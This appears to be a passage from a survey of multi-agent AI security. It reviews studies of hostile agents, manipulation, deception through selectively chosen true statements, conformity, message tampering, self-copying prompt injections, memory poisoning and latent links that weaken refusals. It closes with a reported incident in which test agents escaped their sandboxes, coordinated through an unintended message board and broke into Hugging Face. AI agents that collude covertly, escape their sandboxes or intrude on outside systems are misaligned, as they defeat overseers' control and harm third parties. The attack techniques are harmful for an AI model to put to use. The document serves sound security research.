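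Anand and Pappas then added a program that discarded the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them. The honest agents now agreed in nearly every run, even with more hostile members than the theorem allows. But the saboteurs had orders to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes, and nobody told them about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers within the honest agents' range. A broken agent that sends wild numbers would not adapt this way, so success against broken agents is weak evidence of protection against an adversary.

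### Terrarium: private data lost, joint performance almost unchanged

A hostile agent can also steal information or stop the group from working. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested these attacks in an environment where agents communicate through blackboards, shared logs that members can read and add to. Ten GPT-4.1-mini agents with private preferences had to schedule meetings. A joint score from 0 to 100 measured how well the schedule suited the whole group.

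In the privacy test, one agent had received personal information from another and had been instructed not to reveal such information. A hostile agent asked for it and obtained it with 100% accuracy, as judged by a language model. In another test, the attacker overflowed the agents' contexts. This caused an error in all 30 runs and cost only a fraction as much as the scheduling task.

Attempts to spoil the schedule had much less effect.

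| Attack on the schedule | Joint score | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8 | – |
| Hostile member | 81.7 | 0.1 |
| Outsider corrupts messages once | 80.8 | 1.0 |
| Outsider corrupts messages twice | 80.6 | 1.2 |
| Outsider corrupts messages three times | 79.1 | 2.7 |

The paper reports a spread of 9.6 points around the score with a hostile member, so a loss of 0.1 is indistinguishable from no effect. That much variation could also have hidden a small real effect.

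Yet in the body of the paper, Nakamura and colleagues write that one adversarial agent is "sufficient to misalign the entire system". This seems stronger than the data support, because they measure misalignment by the drop in the joint score, so even a tiny drop can count as a successful attack. The passage doesn't give the size of the drop. In their results section, they describe the reductions as not significant and the impact as relatively weak, and the table supports this description.

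The small loss doesn't show that hostile members are generally harmless to joint decisions, because this saboteur could only alter messages on its own blackboard and communicate its own preferences, and it was one of ten agents contributing to the score. A group average can also hide a large loss to one member, such as a person whose meetings are all scheduled for times they can't attend.

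## Manipulation between agents

Manipulation means using deception or pressure to influence another agent's beliefs or choices, against the interests of that agent's owner. A hostile agent that can manipulate others may do more damage than the saboteur in Terrarium, because honest agents then carry out the harmful decision themselves.

### Persuasion, bargaining and prompt injection

Suppose the shop's assistant is trying to get Maria's assistant to choose the 580-euro washing machine over the 480-euro one. It could send a complete test report showing that the cheaper machine wears out quickly. This is honest persuasion even if the shop profits from it, because Maria would still accept the argument if she knew how and why the shop had made it.

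The shop's assistant could instead refuse to lower the price and announce that the offer ends at midnight. If the deadline is real, this is hard bargaining, because Maria's assistant is under pressure but has accurate information about its options. Inventing the deadline would be manipulation. Pressure that doesn't change the deal, such as repeating a demand twenty times to an agent that tends to give in, is also manipulation.

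An assistant that falls for prompt injection buys the machine because it mistakes the attacker's text for an instruction. Manipulation instead convinces the assistant that the purchase serves Maria, so the false deadline could still fool an assistant that ignores every instruction from the shop.

Manipulation doesn't require an attacker. In *MAGPIE*, Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) simulated 200 negotiations among groups of agents that had private interests but no orders to do harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro used manipulation in 38.2% of cases.

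### Misleading with true statements

A sender can deceive without making a single false statement. Suppose Maria's assistant considers a machine equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. Buyers give a reliable machine a good review 80% of the time and an unreliable one 40% of the time. If three randomly chosen reviews are all good, the probability that the machine is reliable rises to

0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.4³) ≈ 0.89.

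But if the shop picked those three out of twenty, they are almost worthless as evidence. Even an unreliable machine would get at least three good reviews out of twenty more than 99% of the time, so the probability should stay close to 50%.

The reviews are genuine, but the shop deceives Maria's assistant by passing off a selection as a fair sample. An ordinary sales page that lists only a machine's strengths is different, because buyers know that the seller chose what to include and can allow for it. A definition of manipulation that required a false statement would not cover the shop's hidden selection of reviews.

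Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lying with Truths*, tested this kind of deception on 14 models. They required each piece of evidence to be true by itself, which they call local truth. Together, the evidence is a "global lie" if it makes a fabricated explanation seem more probable than the real one.

The researchers collected social media posts about six news events, using only those that annotators had marked as true or as not rumours. A team of attacking agents selected and arranged posts to support a rumour about one of the events, then published them through several accounts. The target model read the posts and reported what it thought had happened. Commercial models adopted the rumour in 74.4% of cases on average, and open-weight models in 70.6%.

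Newer and larger commercial models generally adopted the rumour less often. Claude 3 Haiku adopted it in 91.5% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in 42.4%. Among the GPT-4.1 models, the rate fell from 85.5% for the smallest to 65.9% for the largest. Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that stronger reasoning makes models more susceptible, because a model that looks harder for connections finds more false ones. In their small direct test, asking two open-weight models to reason step by step raised the success rate by 3.1 and 4.7 percentage points on one event.

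The deception also spread beyond the original targets. When other models reviewed the targets' reports, either by majority vote or as a judge with access to the posts, they accepted the rumour more than 60% of the time. The targets did not intend to deceive anyone and sincerely defended their mistaken conclusions.

The study does not test deception by true statements alone, because the attackers controlled all the accounts but made them look independent, which is itself a lie. Some of the rumours were also unverified rather than known to be false, so a model that believed one was not necessarily wrong.

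### One liar among four informants

Plain false reports are easier to catch if someone else can contradict them. Anthropic tested whether its models would notice such reports. A listener agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a situation it could not observe. It relied entirely on four scripted informants whose knowledge partly overlapped. One of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that an informant might be unreliable.

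The models chose routes less accurately as the liar lied more often. At high rates of lying, Mythos 5 still scored near 0.85, while the Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusts every report and one that excludes an informant as soon as two others have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy.

The liar in this test followed a script and had to make claims that others could check. It might have done more damage by telling the truth until an important decision, or by lying only about facts that no other informant could see. Spotting a liar also helps only if the agent acts on it, and the models that Robinson and colleagues tested often didn't. Anthropic similarly concludes that its models understand that sources have their own incentives but don't reliably use this knowledge unless prompted.

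### One honest agent with the decisive fact

An agent that disbelieves whoever disagrees with the group will catch many liars, but it will also dismiss an honest agent that knows something the others don't. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, which *Consilience* (2026) traces to 1985 work by Stasser and Titus.

Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. All of them know three advantages of the first flat and one advantage of the second. The second flat has four more advantages, each known to a different agent. Every agent sees three advantages against two and prefers the first flat. If they pooled their knowledge, they would see three against five and choose the second.

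Anthropic gave groups of four agents decisions of this kind about hiring, investment and property, running 400 episodes for each model. After a discussion, each agent voted for one of two options. A majority voted for the better option in about 85% of episodes with groups of Mythos 5 agents, compared with 17% to 36% with groups of the other models. If each agent had voted by tossing a coin, the better option would have won a majority, at least three of the four votes, in about 31% of episodes, so most of the discussions did little or nothing to help the agents choose the better option.

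A single agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Anthropic's agents could therefore evaluate the evidence, so the groups must have failed to share it or to give it enough weight. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) also compares groups with a fully informed single agent to separate failures of interaction from failures of individual reasoning.

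### Why more suspicion cannot fix both failures

Consider an agent that hears 100 reports from lone dissenters and rejects a fixed share x of them, without being able to tell which are false. In a group with a persistent liar, perhaps 80 of these reports are false. The agent makes a mistake whenever it believes a false report or rejects a true one, so its expected number of mistakes is

80(1 − x) + 20x = 80 − 60x.

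In a mostly honest group where dissenters often hold a decisive fact, perhaps only 20 of the 100 reports are false. The expected number of mistakes is then

20(1 − x) + 80x = 20 + 60x.

If the agent raises x from 0.2 to 0.8, its mistakes fall from 68 to 32 in the first group and rise from 32 to 68 in the second. It can do well in both only by distinguishing true reports from false ones. If it could reject 90% of the false reports and only 10% of the true ones, it would make ten mistakes in each group.

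Mythos 5 did best in both of Anthropic's experiments, so models can improve on both problems at once. But less suspicion would not fully solve the hidden-fact problem, because agents may never mention what only they know, as people sometimes don't in the human studies that Anthropic cites.

An agent can distrust an honest source even when it has proof that the source is honest. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) gave models the history of a game in which a scorekeeper reported the points a player won. The models knew that the scorekeeper might have started to report the opposite of every result. They also saw one independently verified result, which was enough to tell whether it had. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model caught every lying scorekeeper but called an honest one a liar 38% of the time, even when nothing in the game had changed. The model is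 older and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning. A model that could reason through the evidence first might do better.

### Fake credentials, urgency and simulated trade

An agent often can't check a claim, so it may judge the source instead. This lets a manipulator gain trust by inventing an award or an official rule. A manipulator can also create false urgency to leave the agent less time to check.

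*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested several such tactics in a simulated market. Customers' assistants looked for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. Some businesses put manipulative claims in their descriptions, including fake awards and certificates, invented popularity, and warnings that competitors' food was unsafe. Other descriptions contained prompt injections, one of which combined a false emergency with an instruction to avoid the competitors.

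Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted most of them, although Gemini was vulnerable to the stronger prompt injection in the restaurant market. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B to send all their payments to the manipulative business. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B also sent it extra payments when it faked credentials or popularity.

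The successful resistance is encouraging, but most of the claims resembled crude advertising and did not adapt to the customer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Loyal Agents* that the newer GPT-5.5 changed its financial advice in response to invented endorsements and urgent wording, even though it had information about how much ready cash the users needed.

A business in Microsoft's market could also gain an advantage without deception, by replying first. When identical businesses competed, every model strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. This bias makes manipulation more dangerous, because an assistant that accepts the first offer never sees a competing one that might expose a false claim about prices or availability.

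### Apparent majorities

Agreement among several agents is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose six agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70% of the time, and nothing else favours either answer. If all six independently give the same answer, the odds that it is right are (0.7/0.3)⁶, or about 161 to 1. If five of them copied the sixth, the odds are only 7 to 3. Yang and colleagues warn that shared sources or an attacker's influence can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. An attacker who can register six accounts can fake this agreement without persuading anyone.

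*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured how models respond to such majorities. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw the answers of six simulated peers and then answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

| Peers' answers | Right answers changed to wrong (%) | Wrong answers changed to right (%) |
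|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 15.6 | 32.7 |
| All wrong | 62.9 | – |
| All right | – | 51.5 |

A unanimous majority thus did more harm when it was wrong than good when it was right. This may be partly because the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. The peers also gave no reasons, and reasons might have helped a mistaken model more than a correct one.

Labelling one peer as an authority, such as a team leader, had a smaller effect. When peers disagreed with each other, the label raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 20.6%. The four models tested were small, and their susceptibility to peers varied widely. When all peers gave the same wrong answer, Qwen2.5-7B gave up 95.5% of its right answers and Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4%. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an earlier study in which all eleven models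 conformed to their peers, but larger models were more independent.

Conformity also depends on who the peers appear to be. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) found that group membership systematically affects how readily models follow a majority. An attacker who can choose how its fake agents present themselves may therefore need fewer of them.

### Attacks on debating agents

Developers sometimes have agents debate a question so that good arguments expose errors. But agents that try to reach agreement may adopt a persuasive argument that is wrong. *MADBench* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which one hostile agent in a debate of three lowered accuracy by 10 to nearly 40 percentage points.

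*Persuasion from Within* (2026) tested a stronger attack, in which a hostile insider tried to persuade the other agents to accept wrong answers. Honest agents were right 68.9% of the time without an attack and 25.4% of the time with one. Three defences that filtered the insider's influence helped only partly.

| Defence | Honest agents' accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.4 |
| CP-WBFT filter | 32.3 |
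| SAC filter | 36.8 |
| W-MSR filter | 46.1 |
| Training against persuasive insiders | 68.8 |

Training the honest agents against such insiders almost eliminated the damage. Without an attack, the trained agents' accuracy was 71.3%, slightly above the original level, so the training had not made them too stubborn to debate. The attack failed in certain networks where the insider could reach only one other agent, such as when it was at the end of a chain. A developer could therefore also limit the damage by restricting which agents can address each other, but an honest agent with a decisive fact would then find it harder to reach the group.

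### Extracting private facts over several turns

A manipulator may want information rather than a particular decision. It can provide useful service first, then ask for private details as if the job required them. *CONVERSE* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants that planned travel, bought property or arranged insurance for a simulated user. Each assistant had access to the user's files and tools and dealt with an external service agent that was secretly hostile.

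The test included 864 attacks. In 611 of them, the service agent sought private information. The other 253 were security attacks, in which the service agent tried to get the assistant to take a harmful action, such as cancelling an appointment, sending a damaging email or buying an unnecessary upgrade.

In one conversation, the service agent first recommended places in Europe for a user called Emma to climb and dive. In its next message, it asked for her medical insurance number, claiming that Greek providers needed it for safety clearance. In other conversations, the agent asked for a doctor's name or the names of relatives only after the itinerary was fully priced. The assistants in these examples never asked which provider had set the rule or where it was written down.

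Some requests were partly legitimate, which made it harder to know how much to disclose. When the service agent asked about recent purchases of outdoor gear, the assistant could have answered that Emma had her own equipment. Instead, it listed the date, price and shop for each purchase. Claude Sonnet 4 often made this kind of mistake. In the insurance tasks, attacks succeeded 94.1% of the time when a less detailed answer would have been appropriate, and 57.7% of the time when the information was unrelated to the task.

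The table gives success rates for all three kinds of task and how much of the required plan each model completed in the privacy tests.

| Model | Privacy attacks that succeeded (%) | Security attacks that succeeded (%) | Plan completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.7 | 60.4 | 96.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.9 | 10.7 | 96.3 |
| o3-mini | 60.4 | 36.8 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.9 | 23.9 | 82.8 |

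Gomaa and colleagues conclude that stronger models leak more private information, and their privacy results mostly support this. On the travel tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (67.2% compared with 27.6%), and Claude Sonnet 4 leaked more than Claude Haiku 3.5 (55.8% compared with 32.5%). A model that does more of the work may leak more because it exchanges more information. But o3-mini was an exception, since it completed less of the plan than Gemini 2.5 Flash and still leaked more.

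The conclusion doesn't extend to security attacks. Claude Sonnet 4 completed almost as much of the plan as GPT-5 but was far less likely to take a harmful action. An assistant can therefore be useful without doing whatever a service agent suggests.

Success rates also varied with the type of attack. Against GPT-5, attempts to sell unwanted services succeeded in 48% to 66% of cases, depending on the kind of task, and attempts to misuse the user's email succeeded in 68% to 100%. Attacks often worked by describing harm as an improvement. In one case, a user asked an assistant to evaluate their sports insurance and suggest improvements. The service agent proposed cancelling existing cover to avoid paying twice, and the assistant cancelled two policies without checking that the new one covered the same activities.

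These results don't show how much the gradual approach itself contributed, because Gomaa and colleagues examined seven conversations closely to illustrate the tactics but did not compare them with direct requests for the same facts. Agents also leak information when nobody is trying to extract it. In the negotiations that Juneja and colleagues simulated, agents explicitly told to protect certain facts still revealed between 25.0% and 56.0% of them at least in part. Finally, the assistants in the ConVerse tests had no trusted source to check the service agent's claims against. A real assistant that could look up a diving centre's rules might resist more of these attacks.

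### Training agents to protect their owners

If models are easy to manipulate because developers train them to be helpful to whoever is talking, different training might solve the problem. The debate experiment supports this for one kind of attack. *Loyal Agents* tested a broader approach, with 10,298 examples of negotiations, complaints, applications, financial advice and similar tasks.

Huang and colleagues divide loyalty into two skills. An agent should avoid revealing private facts that another party could exploit, and it should base its decisions on evidence its owner has authorised rather than on manipulative claims. To train the first skill, they gave a second model the conversation, but not the owner's private file, and had it act as the opponent by guessing the private facts from the agent's reply.

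A judge model then scored how useful the reply was to the owner (U) and how much it had leaked (L), both from 0 to 1. More sensitive facts counted for up to three times as much as the least sensitive ones. The agent's reward was

R = U − 0.5L.

For example, a reply that fully achieves the goal but reveals every private fact scores 0.5, while one that achieves two-thirds of the goal and reveals nothing scores 0.67. Refusing to say anything useful scores at most 0, so the agent can't get a good score just by staying silent.

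For the second skill, the agent had to choose among options after reading both genuine and manipulative material. It earned the full reward of 1 only if it made the choice that the genuine evidence supported and cited that evidence to support its reasons. A correct choice with unsupported reasons earned 0.5, and a wrong choice earned −0.5 or less. During training, each model produced several answers to each prompt and learned to favour those that scored above their average.

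| Model | Private information leaked (%) | Usefulness to the owner (%) | Correct decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before → after | 57.7 → 19.0 | 52.5 → 59.5 | 53.7 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | 37.0 → 5.6 | 58.1 → 62.8 | 58.6 → 71.3 |
| Marin-8B, before → after | 56.6 → 13.0 | 51.5 → 62.5 | 51.6 → 80.5 |
| GPT-5.5, without this training | 19.3 | 65.0 | 84.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, without this training | 11.3 | 65.8 | 87.9 |

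The training made all three small models leak less and become more useful, but they still made more wrong decisions under manipulation than the two commercial models. Simply instructing a model to be loyal had mixed results. It roughly halved leakage for Llama-3.1-8B but barely changed it for Marin-8B, and it improved Qwen3-4B's decisions more than training did.

Most of the improvement carried over to an opponent not used in training, against which Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B kept 86.5% and 82.5% of their reduction in leakage. But neither opponent learned from its failures, and the researchers measured leakage one reply at a time. A patient opponent could still assemble a secret from several harmless-looking replies, a danger that ConVerse illustrates.

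The two skills also interfered with each other during training. Qwen3-4B earned a reward of 0.62 for protecting information when trained only on that skill, compared with 0.50 when trained on both. Trained agents sometimes volunteered a supporting fact. In other cases, they ignored the manipulative claims but reasoned badly about the genuine evidence. The reasons they cited improved partly because they gave fewer of them.

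An agent loyal to its owner can harm other people by hiding what they have a right to know. Huang and colleagues left out cases where the law or an institution requires disclosure, such as earlier visa refusals on an immigration application. They found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1% of sampled replies, with similar rates before and after training, so training did not seem to make the models lie more to protect secrets.

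The examples also specified which facts were safe to share. Agents working in a group often have to decide this themselves, and one that has learned to be discreet might withhold a fact that would change the others' minds. Developers could check for this by running the hidden-fact test before and after loyalty training.

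## Unsafe channels between agents

An agent that is loyal to its owner and hard to manipulate can still do harm if it acts on a message that its partner never sent. The fault then lies in the channel between them. A channel is unsafe if it lets someone forge a message, alter it on the way or read it without permission, or if the system's designers did not intend the channel to exist.

A channel between two agents can be unsafe even when both agents are honest. Suppose the courier's agent writes to Maria's assistant, "Delivery on Thursday at noon, nothing more to pay." If the channel doesn't verify who sent a message, a fraudster can send a different one in the courier's name. If it doesn't protect the text, someone can change "nothing" to "40 euros" on the way. If strangers can read it, a thief can learn when a new washing machine will be delivered to Maria's door. And if the two agents also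 leave each other notes in a shared delivery calendar, neither Maria nor the courier company will know to look there.

A channel that is safe in one respect may be unsafe in another. Encrypting the calendar notes would hide them from thieves, but also from the agents' supervisors. Yang and colleagues point out that agents can also coordinate secretly through messages that look valid.

Agents often exchange messages without strict guarantees of who wrote them or whether they were altered, according to *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (2025). Any such guarantees also have to be enforced. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) found that signing every action in a simulated town of Grok agents did not reduce crime until something checked the signed entries. When one organisation kept the central record and cheated, 71 crimes by its own agents were let through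 and all 55 of its false reports against innocent agents were upheld.

### Tampering with messages between honest agents

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested what an attacker can do without controlling any member of a team. They used an outside agent to intercept messages meant for one team member and send it instructions that served the attacker's goal. The outside agent revised these instructions as the conversation developed. The attacker knew the team's task but not its structure, and couldn't change the team's agents, tools or other messages.

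The attacker tried to make the team change its answers to multiple-choice questions, add an unwanted file-scanning function to a program, or refuse to help. In a chain, each agent passed its work to the next. In a tree, agents discussed the task in pairs and reported to agents above them. In a fully connected team, every agent could talk to every other agent. The table gives attack success rates for GPT-4o teams built with AutoGen, a common framework for multi-agent systems.

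| Team structure | Altered biology answers (%) | Unwanted code added (%) | Refused biology questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.1 | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Tree | 40.7 | 90.4 | 93.7 |
| Fully connected | 43.9 | 96.3 | 94.9 |
| Random connections | 51.5 | 82.6 | 89.2 |

Chains did worst on altered answers, probably because the last agent relied entirely on what the victim passed on. Huang, Zhou and colleagues also found that linear teams were the most fragile after a faulty member was planted in them. Discussion protected the other teams only when members had a reason to object. An altered answer is visibly wrong, but an extra function doesn't stop a program from working, and honest agents mostly let it through.

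The structures are hard to compare because their teams differed in size. The chain and the fully connected team had three agents, the random team had four and the tree had six. In a second framework, Camel, the fully connected team altered its biology answers 68.2% of the time. In AutoGen, the attack's success rate against the fully connected team rose from 43.9% to 95.3% when the attacker targeted the last of the three speakers with false messages instead of the second.

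He and colleagues then attacked two published systems that imitate a software company. MetaGPT, a chain of agents with no step for correcting errors, added the unwanted code in at least 75.7% of cases, whichever agent the attacker targeted. ChatDev never added it when the target was the chief executive or product officer. When the target was the technology officer or the programmer, who help write the code, the attack succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases. He and colleagues attribute ChatDev's resistance to its rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase and so leave less room for stray instructions.

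These rates apply only when the attacker already controls the route, so they don't measure how often such attacks would happen. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* notes that some frameworks pass messages through function calls or between processes, where an outsider would first have to break into the software. Messages between companies cross networks, so the recipient needs a way to authenticate the sender.

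### Instructions that copy themselves

Honest agents can pass on harmful text themselves, so an attacker doesn't need to control the channel between them. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, hid a prompt injection in emails, PDFs and web pages. The injection contained instructions to abandon the agent's job, carry out a task for the attacker and include these same instructions in the agent's output. The first agent followed them, and the next agent read its output and did the same. An outsider's instructions could therefore reach an agent with no access to outside documents.

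Lee and Tiwari tested this on chains of agents running GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past the second agent. Self-copying instructions went further, though they succeeded about 20% less often than when all agents shared the full history. But when agents shared the history and had to cooperate to steal data, the non-copying instructions did slightly better in longer chains, probably because copying the text gave each agent another chance to make a mistake.

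GPT-4o was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo at recognising the attack, but the attack still succeeded more often against GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model, more often garbled the instructions or failed to act on them.

Lee and Tiwari also tried simple defences. Labelling each message with the name of the agent that wrote it lowered the success rate by only 5%. Marking agents' text with a special symbol stopped every attack at first, but 76% succeeded once the researchers adapted the attack. Using both measures together stopped every attack. However, they wrote their attacks by hand and warn that automatically generated ones might succeed.

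### How fast an infection spreads

Also in 2024, Gu, Zheng and colleagues simulated a population of agents that exchanged images (*Agent Smith*). Each agent kept an album of images it had seen. In every round, the agents were paired at random, and one agent in each pair chose an image from its album and sent it to the other with a question. The other agent answered and saved the image. The attacker put one doctored image into one agent's album. This image made agents produce harmful text, and questioners tended to choose it whatever the topic.

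Let c be the share of agents that carry the image. An infected questioner infects a healthy answerer with probability β, and an infected agent recovers in each round with probability γ. The chance that a pair consists of an infected questioner and a healthy answerer is c(1 − c). Since there is one pair for every two agents, the share in the next round is

(1 − γ)c + ½βc(1 − c).

If β is 0.8, γ is 0.1 and 10% of agents carry the image at the start, then 12.6% carry it at the next step (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.126). The table continues this calculation and compares it with two other cases.

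| Round | Certain infection, no recovery (β = 1, γ = 0) | Slow recovery (β = 0.8, γ = 0.1) | Fast recovery (β = 0.8, γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 14.5% | 12.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 15.7% | 7.4% |
| 3 | 28.9% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 51.1% | 28.7% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 55.5% | 2.7% |

When few agents carry the image, each carrier infects β/2 others per round on average and recovers with probability γ. The infection therefore dies out if β is at most 2γ. Otherwise the infected share approaches 1 − 2γ/β, which is 75% if recovery is as slow as γ = β/8. A defence can work without blocking every infection if agents recover fast enough.

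Large populations offer little protection because early growth is exponential. With certain infection and no recovery, the number of carriers grows by half in each early round, so a population a thousand times larger needs only about 17 more rounds. Gu and colleagues calculate 14, using a continuous version of the equation. In their simulation of a million agents, nearly all were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. Under the round-by-round equation, infection from a single carrier would take about 39 rounds to pass 95%, so the equation is a better guide to the pattern of the spread than to its exact speed.

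Every agent in the simulation ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so one image worked on all of them. The agents also chatted at random. Agents that run different models and talk only when a task requires it would probably have a lower β.

In a later review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang and colleagues cite one in which a failure to respond spread between agents, so that an attack on one stopped others from working. They also found that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread, although both matter equally in the equation. Anderson cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found the spread of harmful ideas between agents easy to mitigate at present. He cautions that this may be partly because ideas that would really catch on are hard to simulate. Another 2026 study, by Weckbecker and colleagues, examined spread through associations that are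 not apparent in what a text says. Anderson expects this kind of spread to be much harder to filter.

### Influence that stays in memory

Whether an infection lasts depends largely on what agents store. In Gu and colleagues' simulation, an agent recovered only when newer images pushed the doctored one out of its album. An agent receives an image about every second round, so an image stays in an album of ten for about 20 rounds. Ignoring repeat infections, the recovery rate γ is then roughly 1/20, and the infection dies out only if the transmission rate β is at most 10%. With an album of two, γ is about 1/4, and the infection dies out even if β is as high as 50%. A longer memory may make an agent more useful, but it also gives the image more chances to spread.

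Many agents select memories by more than age. In a simulated town built by Lee and Tiwari, agents retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A language model rated the importance of the attackers' text at an average of 1.9 out of 10, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the attackers wrote the text to manipulate the rating as well, it scored 10. Agents then kept retrieving it, which also raised its recency score. It reached every agent after about five turns in a town of 10 and about 11 turns in a town of 50.

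Agents in that town had separate memories, so the text had to pass from one to the next in conversation. A shared memory removes this step. Suppose the shop's assistant gets a false note, "This shop always delivers on time", into a memory that Maria's assistant shares with her relatives' assistants. Her sister's assistant summarises the note in a list of recommended shops, and her father's assistant uses the list to plan a purchase. Maria can block the shop and delete the note, but the list and the plan remain, and neither mentions the shop's assistant as the source.

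To undo the damage, Maria would need a record of everything the agents derived from the note. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that if agents have already used false information to start other agents or grant permissions, removing the source doesn't reverse those actions.

### Links that carry numbers instead of words

Agents usually exchange text, which a person can read. Researchers are also developing learned links that pass one model's internal numerical representations directly to another, saving the time and computation needed to write and reread messages. Two models may represent the same thing with different numbers, so a small trained component translates the sender's representations into input for the receiver. Training changes only this component, not the models.

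Huzaifa, Mavali and Eisenhofer (2026), in *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether such links preserve the models' safety training. They trained the links only on harmless tasks, then gave the systems harmful requests from four standard tests. The table gives the average harmful compliance score, from 0 (none) to 100.

| System | Text messages | Learned links |
|---|---|---|
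| Two agents | 4.4 | 31.1 |
| Three agents in sequence | 3.2 | 31.7 |
| Two experts and a summariser | 12.5 | 20.8 |

With the links, harmful compliance rose in eleven of the twelve combinations of system and test. The links also cut computing time and mostly improved performance on mathematics and science questions. A developer who checked only speed and accuracy, or who tested each agent separately, would miss the increase in harmful compliance.

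The link seems to have made the receiver less likely to begin its answer with a refusal. In the two-agent system, the probability of a refusal at the start was 0.84 with text messages and 0.29 with the learned link. When the researchers forced the answer to begin with "No", the harmful compliance score fell from 31.1 to 3.7, so the receiver could still refuse, but the link steered it towards answering. Huzaifa and colleagues suggest that this happened because the training rewarded completed tasks and did not reward preserving refusals.

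An attacker can make the effect much worse. When harmful examples made up about a tenth of the training data, the average score across the three systems rose from 27.9 to 58.2. Training that directly rewarded harmful compliance raised it to 76.9, and accuracy in mathematics also improved slightly. The researchers reversed much of the damage by retraining the links to penalise harmful answers, without changing the models.

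The models had only one to eight billion parameters, and larger ones may refuse more reliably. Still, the experiment shows that a channel can be unsafe without an attacker, a dishonest agent or a forged message. The idea of integrity is also harder to apply here, because a learned link is supposed to change the message. A developer can't compare what arrived with what the sender wrote, so they have to test how the whole system behaves.

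### How OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had coordinated through a channel nobody had intended to create. In Anthropic's pricing game, by contrast, the researchers supplied the private channel that sellers used to fix prices.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit a known weakness in software. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared a service that supplied software packages, and according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they used it as a message board. This required only the ordinary access they needed to install software.

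Some agents then found a way through the service to the internet. Between 10 and 13 July, they entered Hugging Face's systems using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials that others had exposed online. They ran their own code on 41 of the workers behind its dataset service and downloaded four private code repositories.

METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the safety organisation Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Agents chose names, divided up the work and passed on what they had learned. One coordinator gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and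 the group reached milestones that its members couldn't have reached alone.

METR and Redwood concluded that ethical doubts very rarely limited what the agents did. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that one agent declined to use a key it had found because of the ethical risks, but kept taking part in the attack. Agents did reject a plan to approach a dataset's owner for access, because it would be social engineering (tricking a person).

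### Missed warnings and relaxed safeguards

OpenAI traced the message board's first notes to training runs in May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a request in case another agent had it. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff linked to agents using the package service as a message board. But the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents had built a new board by the next day. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the communication at the time.

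Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, which OpenAI acknowledged in its first public statement. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its agents to it on 20 July, after contacting Hugging Face about credentials found in a separate investigation. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI has since slowed its research to improve security.

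The incident is also a real case of influence outlasting the agents that exerted it. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared store and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. They didn't need to communicate with the earlier agents.

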